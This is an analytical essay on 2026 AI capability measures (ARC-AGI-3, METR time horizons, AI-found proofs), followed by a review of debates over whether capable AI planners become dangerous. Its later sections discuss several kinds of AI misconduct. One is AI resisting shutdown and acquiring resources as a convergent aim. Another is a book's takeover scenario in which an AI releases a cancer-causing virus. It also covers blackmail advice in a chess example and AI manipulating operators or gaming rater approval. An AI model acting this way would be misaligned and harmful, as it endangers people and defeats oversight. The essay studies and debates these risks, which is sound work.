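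The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten people try each one, and kept only games that at least two of them finished on first sight, so an individual person may well get stuck. AI systems also lose marks for wasted moves. The score for each level is:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions that a fairly good human player needed, and a is the number that the AI took. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Testers stop the AI after about five times as many actions as the human took, so an AI that finished every level just inside that limit would score only 4%.

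When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The foundation had also hired researchers to write harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a game and control what it sees and remembers. The researchers built the harnesses around three of the games, and the foundation then tried them on others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model could evidently read the screen and press the right keys once somebody had supplied a suitable strategy, but a strategy that people had worked out for some games did not work in others.

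By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What the two harnesses measure

ARC Prize ran Astra with both the standard harness and the provider adapter harness, at six reasoning settings. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history instead of dropping it.

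| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The network was the same in both, so the gap comes from what it could remember. Working in the standard harness is like two drivers swapping places at every junction, each leaving the other a short note. They would take more wrong turnings than a single driver, even if both could read a map well.

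OpenAI had already made this argument about an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester had scored 48% on the same games.

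The adapter contains nothing about the games, unlike the strategies that researchers wrote for Opus 4.6, so its higher score does not come from heuristics that people supplied. But ARC Prize could not see the private reasoning that the adapter preserved, so the near-perfect runs are weaker evidence of how Astra played. The standard harness is also the better guide to progress. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, which mixes the two conditions. It is fairer to compare scores on the standard harness alone, which rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September, still a very large change in under six months.

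Oddly, Astra did better in the standard results with no reasoning than with a little. With nowhere else to think, it may have done more of its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps. The no-reasoning runs were also the most expensive, which fits this explanation.

### How Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in its own compact notation for objects, positions and rules. One line listed three planned changes to a pair of coloured mechanisms, in order. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind trial and error would have used far more. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded, but found that once a frontier model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

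ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run programs, separate from the test that produced the headline scores. In a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added the rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. In other games, it wrote search algorithms and planners. A world model and a search are hard to identify in a network's activations, but here they were written in files that anyone could read. However, a model that can write a planner does not necessarily plan in the same way when it has to play without one.

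It is also unclear from the scores how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation had warned that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of lookalike games, and it suspected that something similar had happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think had used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. If Astra was trained on thousands of similar games, it had an advantage over a person encountering them for the first time. It would still have needed to learn something fairly general from them, because the private games' mechanics overlap little with those of the public games.

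### Tasks measured in human hours

People can finish most of these games in a few minutes. For longer work, the usual measure comes from the AI evaluator METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself take more or less than two hours.

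METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated models' time horizons, the task length at which a model fails half the time. The horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Estimating a horizon requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models failed few of METR's tasks.

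In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. But long tasks are expensive to time, because a 40-hour task takes a human tester a working week. A single tester may also be unusually fast or slow.

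Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the results even on the older tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for people who failed a task, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that no human had completed, where METR relied on an estimate. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 10 hours could really be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

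A tenfold increase in the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. METR's method assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On a chart, the increase from 3 to 30 minutes could look like the "phase shift" that Soares predicted.

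### A half-life for success

A horizon gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time, but a plan that matters usually needs better odds. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate them in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its probability of success is then:

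p(t) = 2^(−t / T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. This is the earlier calculation about compounding errors, with minutes of work in place of steps.

A model with a 60-minute horizon should succeed at 79% of 20-minute tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It should reach a 99% success rate only on tasks shorter than a minute. A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a task that takes a human 160 hours, or about a month of work, roughly once in a thousand attempts.

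Under Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. He found that this fitted METR's data well, and took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He left open whether the model would hold for other collections of tasks, and later figures suggest that it often doesn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Squaring 46% gives a prediction of 21% for the longer tasks. In March, the two figures were 23% and 13%, and the prediction for the longer tasks was 5%.

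Fithian's result does not fit the model well either. With a 60-minute horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 98% on 2-minute tasks and 71% on 30-minute tasks, but Fithian found tasks of both lengths almost equally hard.

Success rates may fall more slowly with task length than Ord expected because agents notice and repair their mistakes. But the same pattern could appear without any repair if agents can always do some tasks and never do others, whatever their length. For example, an agent that always completes half the tasks at each length and never completes the other half would have a 50% success rate on both short and long tasks. An average over a mixture of tasks cannot distinguish these explanations, so Ord's formula is safer as a warning about reliability than as a description of why agents fail.

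### Work that a program cannot mark

OpenAI's figures are also well below what METR's time horizons might suggest. METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, yet by October OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of tasks of two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and standards of success all differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the gap is real and growing. He argues that evaluators have to choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that such tasks are tidier than most real work.

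OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents were still weak at research judgement and at planning experiments. Some of their work looked finished but contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

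METR found the same weakness. In one of its new tasks, models had to design an evaluation for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, links this to the limits of reinforcement learning, which is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as when a scientist chooses a new direction for research.

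This unevenness fits Ngo's expectation that a system's abilities would depend on its training. It counts against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's analogy of red and blue cars, since systems that excel at one kind of difficult reasoning have not become equally good at others. He could reply that these kinds of reasoning differ more than red and blue cars do, or that the weaker abilities will just take longer to arrive. The second reply is worth taking seriously, because the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% as recently as March.

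### The theorem and the shallow mind

Yudkowsky had conceded more to shallow patterns in mathematics than anywhere else. In 2021 he allowed that a shallow mind might prove the ABC conjecture. He imagined aliens who promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof, which he took to be only mildly beyond human reach. In that case, he thought, one plausible way to save the world would be to build a shallow mind and let it learn patterns of proof by practising against itself. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, and he was not sure the plan would work, but he told Ngo that "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" might be enough.

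The concession is limited. The mind in his example searches, so he was not granting that heuristics alone could find the proof. Ngo said at once that he had meant a different kind of mind, one that understood mathematics more deeply than any person but might understand little else.

AI systems are now far more capable than they were in 2021. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the institute Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on those 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer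 be used to distinguish the best models.

A system can reach a correct final answer through a good guess or a flawed argument. This is much less likely with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because a small program checks that each line follows by rule from earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written this checker in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. People still need to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they care about.

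In September, Claude completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so the proof is machine-readable, as Yudkowsky's aliens required. Andrew Wiles had published the first valid proof in 1995 (Bailey 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*), so Claude had to make a known argument explicit rather than find a new one.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October are a better test of discovery. An unreleased model produced all of them, and many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. According to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, in the Czech business newspaper e15, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems among them that he had worked on for years. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali says that the model had "solved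 entire research programmes", while the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan cautions that the proofs could still be flawed.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said it had "full confidence" in the proof. Zvi reports in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

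Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This need not contradict what he told Ngo, because he had spoken then of a single theorem slightly out of reach, and mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to be much harder. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians valued such problems partly because a solution would probably require a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected.

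Tao's remark suggests a way to find out which kind of mind produced the proof. If the 76,000 lines contain an idea of that sort, Claude probably found a deep pattern, whereas an enormous chain of familiar techniques would look more like the work of Yudkowsky's shallow mind. Checking the proof in Lean can't distinguish the two, because Lean tests only whether each step follows.

The known details of the method suggest a lot of searching. The e15 report describes a loop in which the AI proposes proofs and Lean rejects those with a faulty step. It also says that about 10,000 cooperating agents took less than four days to produce OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Much of the planning in such a system may lie in how the agents divide up the work and discard failures, which a researcher would miss by looking only at a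 single pass through the network.

### Alignment research

Yudkowsky did not extend his concession to alignment research. He had told Ngo that an AI solving alignment would have to work in more dangerous areas than one designing nanosystems, because it would need to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

Shah told Yudkowsky that he wished more of the debate had been about whether narrow AI could do alignment research better than humans, which he called a major crux. He was optimistic partly because, if it could, people might get a great deal of help before any AI could destroy the world. After Yudkowsky objected to the draft summary, Shah reworded Yudkowsky's view to say that an AI that helps with alignment research enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous. That wording allows for AI systems that help a little, and the disagreement is about whether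 many such systems could together help enough to make a difference.

AI systems now write AI code every day, so part of what Yudkowsky described as a dangerous area has become ordinary work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect of this. According to The Indian Express' summary, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. People still controlled the research and used the models largely as assistants. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

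The assessment concerns research that makes AI more capable. There is little direct evidence on whether AI can do the kind of original research alignment needs. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Because the study covered only two questions, it is better evidence of how agents can fail than of how often they would.

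METR's task of designing evaluations is closer to everyday AI safety work, and the models produced nothing for it that the staff wanted to use. Together, these results suggest that current systems can speed up alignment research but cannot yet do it better than people. They don't yet settle the disagreement between Shah and Yudkowsky. Shah thought that useful help would come gradually, as it seems to be doing with engineering. Yudkowsky had agreed that AI tools might help but doubted that they would be enough. His stronger claim, that AI good enough to be decisive would already be dangerous, will remain untested until some system gets much closer to that level.

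Alignment research faces a further obstacle that the ABC conjecture didn't, because its results are harder to check. A false proof fails Lean's check, but a safety technique that doesn't work may look fine until someone relies on it. So developers can more easily train a model on millions of proofs than on a single reliable judgement about whether a future system will behave well. If heuristics get deeper mainly where feedback is plentiful, alignment research may be among the last kinds of work to benefit.

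### Method, and the distance to an open world

A system that succeeds on a new task can't have retrieved a stored answer, but it may still have applied a general routine, as Gemini did when it put every block on the table. The strongest evidence comes from work people can inspect, such as the planners Astra wrote for its games.

The way these systems search has also changed as they have improved. The winner of the first ARC competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entries of 2025 proposed a solution, checked it and revised it until it stopped improving. Learned heuristics for choosing what to try next had replaced most of the brute-force search, and Go and chess programs combine heuristics and search in the same way. Anyone who asks whether "the AI" consists of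 heuristics therefore has to decide whether to count only the network or also the notes, programs and checkers it works with. Developers use the whole system, which clearly does search.

All these tasks are still far from a high-impact plan. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, have a definite goal and let the player start again after a mistake. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. In mathematics, a wrong attempt harms nobody and a program catches the error. In this year's hacking incidents, agents acted on live computer networks, but they pursued only limited aims over a few days.

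Ord's formula gives a rough idea of how far away current systems are if we consider only the length of the task. Suppose a plan needs 2,000 hours of skilled human work, about one person's working year. An AI would need a horizon of 2,000 hours for an even chance of completing it, and about 13,000 hours for a 90% chance. If horizons started at 16 hours and kept doubling every four months, they would reach 2,000 hours in a little over two years. The formula is probably too pessimistic about long tasks, because real agents seem to do better on them than it predicts. But the trend comes mostly from tasks with a clear right answer, and a plan to change the world would depend on the kind of judgements that METR's staff and Kirgis's study found to be poor.

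## Why capable planning might be dangerous, and the replies

Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, but further premises are needed to conclude that a system that makes such plans is dangerous. In Shah's summary, training selects AI systems for success without determining what they aim at. Survival and resources are useful for most aims, so a plan strong enough to change the world will tend to include securing them, even if people would object.

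### What training leaves open

One weakness of training an AI system on its results is that different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose a depot manager rewards drivers for punctual deliveries. One driver might want the parcels to arrive, another might want the bonus, and a third might want the manager's clock to show a good time. All three deliver on time until the third finds out how to change the clock.

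The blogger Scott Alexander questioned this premise in a chat that followed up the 2021 dialogues. He and Yudkowsky discussed a child whose parents punish her for stealing, who could learn either not to steal or only not to get caught. Most children seem to learn at least some real aversion to stealing, so Alexander asked why an AI would not. Yudkowsky answered that evolution has given children the parts to build a conscience from. He compared this to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. The cold contains no instructions for making fur, and another species may not respond to it at all.

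Yudkowsky also estimated how much room evolution had for such parts. The human genome has 3 billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 megabytes. If a tenth of the genome does anything, and a tenth of that working part wires the brain, the inborn instructions take up about 7.5 megabytes. They evolved slowly, among people who traded favours, cheated and caught cheats. Gradient descent adjusts a far larger network directly and under different pressures, so he saw no reason to expect the same rewards and punishments to have the same effect.

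Alexander offered a rival explanation that doesn't require specialized mental machinery. A five-year-old who tries the rule "don't steal if you'll get caught" will keep getting caught, because she is bad at predicting when that will happen. "Never steal" works better for her, and she may never revise it. An AI might likewise pick up honest habits while it is still too weak to cheat successfully. Yudkowsky agreed that a child could learn some rules this way, but not this one. He pointed out that people solve puzzles about catching cheats much better than logically identical puzzles about letters and numbers. That is good evidence that people have inborn mechanisms for detecting cheats, but weaker evidence about why most people don't cheat.

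Yudkowsky described conditions under which training might be enough. Training situations would have to match those in use exactly, and nothing the system did in training could hurt anyone. The reward would have to capture everything its makers wanted, and the system could not exceed human-level general intelligence. He thought a system trained to collect achievements in the video game Minecraft might meet these conditions, but that no known task that could save the world would. His premise therefore allows for training to shape goals quite well in familiar situations, but a plan to change the world would create unfamiliar ones.

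How people reward an AI during training also matters. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that training on many examples could make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in people. Yudkowsky replied that hard optimisation produces things that merely correlated with the target in training. An obvious candidate for such a thing is doing whatever earns a high rating.

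If raters approve anything that turns out well, the system can raise its score with tricks they don't understand. If they instead judge each step in advance and reject any step whose purpose they can't see, such tricks lower its score. This gives developers some influence over the means as well as the ends. But it also discourages good steps that nobody understands, which are much of what a superhuman planner would offer.

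### Why different goals might favour the same means

Instrumental convergence is easiest to see with goals chosen at random. Suppose an AI could bring about any of ten final states of the world. Switching it off leads to one of them, while keeping it running lets it choose among the other nine. If a goal gives each state a random value, all ten are equally likely to be the best, so staying switched on is the better choice for 90% of these goals. Money and computing power help in the same way, because they let the AI reach more states.

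The result depends on what the goals are about. An AI might care only about the order in which it presses two buttons, left and right, ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences, of which half start with left and half with right. If every sequence has a random value, neither first press has an advantage, and the best behaviour would look like random twitching.

Developers want AI systems that bring about some state of the world, such as a working program or a healthy patient, rather than systems that merely twitch, so the first calculation is the better guide to useful goals. However, developers don't choose goals at random. The goal "Finish this job, then let people switch you off" is among the 10%, and the calculation doesn't measure how hard it would be to train a system to have it.

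In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from facts about the world. If building machines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is true whether or not any AI has thought of it, and a strong enough search for ways to get more paperclips will find it. He added that if people can think of a way for a superintelligence to get more paperclips, we should expect it to do that or something better. That expectation holds only for a system without serious blind spots, and the systems researchers have studied so far have many.

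Seizing resources also takes time and effort. A driver with one parcel to deliver has no reason to buy the depot first, because she is almost certain to succeed without it and the purchase would delay her. The argument therefore applies best to difficult tasks, and to goals that have no natural stopping point or don't include saving effort.

### Ranking every plan that would cure cancer

John Wentworth's version of the argument involves no agent. The LessWrong writer Raemon paraphrased it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), reconstructing a conversation between the two. It starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, since curing cancer takes a lot of money, equipment and cooperation. Most ways of acquiring resources also conflict with something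 people value, because human values are complicated and a plan has to meet many conditions to respect them all. These conflicts exist before anyone chooses a plan or carries one out, and the hard part is finding a plan that both works and is acceptable.

A researcher might answer that she would read the plans and throw out the bad ones. Wentworth thought that people who say this imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Suppose an acceptable plan has to meet 20 separate conditions. If a typical plan has a 50% chance of meeting each one, only about one plan in a million meets them all, and a batch of 100 would almost certainly contain none. If the chance is 95%, about 36 of the 100 will be acceptable.

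The argument depends heavily on where the plans come from. Wentworth's list covers all possible plans, but a language model starts from the kinds of plans that people write, and few of those call for seizing hospitals. Selecting hard for effectiveness could push its plans away from what people would write. Raemon also worried that training a model to produce reasonable-looking plans might teach it to produce harmful plans that look reasonable.

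Ngo replied to the post by replacing "cure cancer" in its argument with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. He conceded that the argument might work for the galaxy, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. He asked what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

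One commenter tried to defend the argument even for chess. An AI searching for the plan most likely to win would account for the chance that its player falls ill or gets overconfident. Its best advice might be to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, hinting that the player knows about his affair, so that the grandmaster loses on purpose. Real chess programs never suggest this because they consider only moves on the board. The ranked list is dangerous partly because it includes everything anyone could do.

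Another commenter proposed that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated from the world, while founding a company also involves outwitting competitors. This fits Ngo's guess that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis as well as for chess. It is unclear where cancer research falls, because it involves patients, laboratories and regulators, but much of the thinking might be done separately from them.

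Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do undesirable things if given almost any task. But he was asking how agentic the first AI able to do a given task would have to be, and he thought this point was very little evidence about that.

### Skill at long tasks as a kind of wanting

Soares later tied danger to the length of tasks. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), he answered people who thought language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. He replied that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not wanting much.

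Soares used "want" in a behavioural sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Yudkowsky had given Alexander a similar test. A blender does not have the goal of blending apples merely because it is good at blending. But if it spat out oranges, climbed off the counter, broke into the fridge for apples and blended those, and did the same in several different houses, he would say it probably had something like a goal. Soares argues that long tasks require this kind of persistence, because unexpected things keep happening and the system has to get back on course each time.

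In the comments, one critic accepted the argument for planning but was less sure about design, since a drawing of a rocket does not produce surprises. Others distinguished being able to plan towards a target from wanting to reach it. Suppose a manager asks a language model for the next step towards some target, carries it out, reports the obstacles that came up, and asks again. Together they keep heading for the target, but the model only answers the latest question, and nothing in it tries to continue if the manager stops asking. Another critic asked which task would settle the matter, and suspected that Soares could keep making the same claim even after AI had made research ten times faster.

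A defender replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt asks for still wants something, which is all Soares had claimed. Whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question. This reply defends the argument by weakening its conclusion. An agent that spends eight hours debugging a program, trying again after every error, wants to fix it in Soares's sense, and its user is usually pleased. The agent would be dangerous only if it wanted something people did not ask for, or persisted when they tried to stop it. The argument therefore still depends on whether training fixes the agent's goal.

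In their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as though it wants things, and that its developers do not get to choose exactly what. According to jdp's review, *jdp reviews iabied*, the book never uses the word "paperclip". Yudkowsky and Soares write instead that a network ends up with "favorite things" that it would want to fill the world with, and that human beings as they are now are probably not among them. jdp considered this a major improvement on earlier predictions that AI would want something meaningless.

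The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that AI systems already make research plans and work through errors. It also recounts the book's takeover story, in which a superintelligent AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The AI gains power by making itself indispensable rather than by seizing resources by force. The story illustrates what convergent means could look like, but it isn't evidence of how likely an AI is to have a goal that would lead it to use them.

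### Ngo's four options

Shah's summary credited Ngo with four ways to get useful work from AI without catastrophe. Ngo asked for some changes. One was to the term "narrow AI", because he also meant to include fairly general systems that were not intelligent and agentic enough to destroy the world.

**Less general or less agentic systems.** In his written case, Ngo began by observing that several "grand challenges", including chess, had been solved by AI systems much less general than people had expected. He also argued that evolution had prepared humans far more for surviving and competing with each other than for science. An AI trained differently might therefore surpass people at science well before it surpassed them at gaining power.

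He asked Yudkowsky how designing nanotechnology differed from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently become very good at. Yudkowsky said his view might depend on the answer. If nanotechnology needed no new kind of thinking, people might be able to design it with an AlphaFold 3 that was just as safe as AlphaFold 2. He doubted this, and cited human history. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they could build nuclear power plants. The same genes helped them make handaxes and outwit one another, and those genes turned out to be enough for nuclear physics.

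Shah thought it would help if the AI only stated plans and people carried them out, because a harmful plan would then have to be complicated enough that the people following it did not notice where it led. Yudkowsky answered that a plan strong enough to save the world would be just as risky if people carried it out. If an AI designed a dangerous nanomachine, he saw no obvious difference between the AI sending the DNA sequence to a laboratory and a person retyping it into an email. He also asked how the AI would choose which plans to show, since an AI that selected for human approval would be searching for whatever people approve of.

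Yudkowsky pointed out that a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is a perfectly safe planner, but it leaves all the hard thinking to Richard. The more of that thinking the AI does, the harder its plan may be to check. He later gave the example of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could verify. This objection is weaker where checking is easy. In mathematics, an AI that states its plans without executing them works well because the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but there is no equivalent for a plan to reorganise an economy.

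Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. In a project with 10,000 hours of thinking, 1% would be 100 hours. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about killing them.

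Ngo also suggested training systems in settings where a long attention span brought no benefit. Yudkowsky's list of precautions similarly included limiting how much the system could attend to and raising the limit slowly. He warned that the system might still get information about the past from whatever it had left behind. The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote to itself between moves in ARC-AGI-3 are a harmless example.

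**Aims about the plan as well as its results.** An AI might, for example, aim to defer to its user or to make plans that people can correct. Yudkowsky accepted that such a mind was possible but didn't know how to build one in the time available. Soares compared a strong plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. The laser must refocus in fog and correct for mirrors. People who try to switch the system off or change its goal also disturb the beam, and a correctable plan has to leave those disturbances alone while correcting for all the others.

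There may be more demand for such systems than this suggests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, commented that people prefer to deal with others who follow rules, because they are easier to trust, and willingly accept some loss of competence in return. Businesses might choose a deferential AI for the same reason, but a developer racing a competitor might be less willing to accept that loss.

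Yudkowsky often asked what the weakened system would be used for, and said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo suggested two uses that might need less power than nanotechnology: monitoring AI projects closely enough that the United States and China could trust a joint project, and finding arguments that would persuade leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky thought the first was either politically impossible or too weak to work, and that the second amounted to superhuman manipulation. Much of their disagreement about safe planning was therefore about politics, and evidence about neural networks will not resolve that part.

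### Whether the aim could be good enough

Shah gave three reasons for being more hopeful. He thought precautions like Ngo's might prevent extinction up to the level of intelligence a pivotal act requires, even if they would fail beyond it. He thought AI systems might turn out to have good enough goals without much special effort. And he expected some coordination to avoid the most dangerous projects. Neither Shah nor Yudkowsky gave probabilities for these. If each had an independent 30% chance of being enough by itself, there would be a 66% chance that at least one was enough.

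Yudkowsky, by contrast, tends to see the problem as a set of difficulties that must all be overcome. He told Alexander that even if several of the things he expected to go wrong in an AI's moral learning went as they do in children, that would not save us. His general complaint about optimists was that they keep their descriptions too abstract, which lets them picture an AI designing protein factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Shah's second reason is open to this complaint, because a goal that is good enough for writing software may not be good enough for running a country.

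Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is one account of how training might give a system several limited goals. A "shard" is an influence on behaviour that training has strengthened in particular contexts. Their example is a baby who learns to grab a juice pouch in front of her. One day she happens to turn round, sees the juice behind her and grabs it, and the reward strengthens turning round as well. The habit gradually becomes connected to her mental picture of the room. Other shards form around other rewards, such as a friendly adult's attention, and each makes her more likely to choose plans that serve it.

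If AI systems develop like this, the argument from instrumental convergence is somewhat weaker. A shard that becomes active only when juice is nearby gives the system no reason to acquire the world's orange groves, and other shards may weigh against such a plan. But Pope and Turner also expected training to penalise a baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and the adult, so the shards have to produce a coherent plan. Soares made a similar point about a planner who trades five oranges for two apples, then the apples for four oranges, and so loses an orange for nothing. Training that removes such waste makes the system behave more as though it had one consistent set of preferences.

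Ngo complained that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated what many machine-learning researchers already assumed, that networks are sets of heuristics. Its supporters had compared most shards to bacteria or thermostats, and he thought this led them to neglect the question he found most interesting, how shards combine into agents. He pointed out that ordinary concern for other people can develop into a thoroughly consequentialist commitment to maximising welfare. Turner answered that he had always meant shards to combine into intelligence, and that he had later found evidence of several context-dependent goals in a network trained to solve mazes. The maze evidence supports the theory's starting point but does not show what happens to such goals in a much more capable planner.

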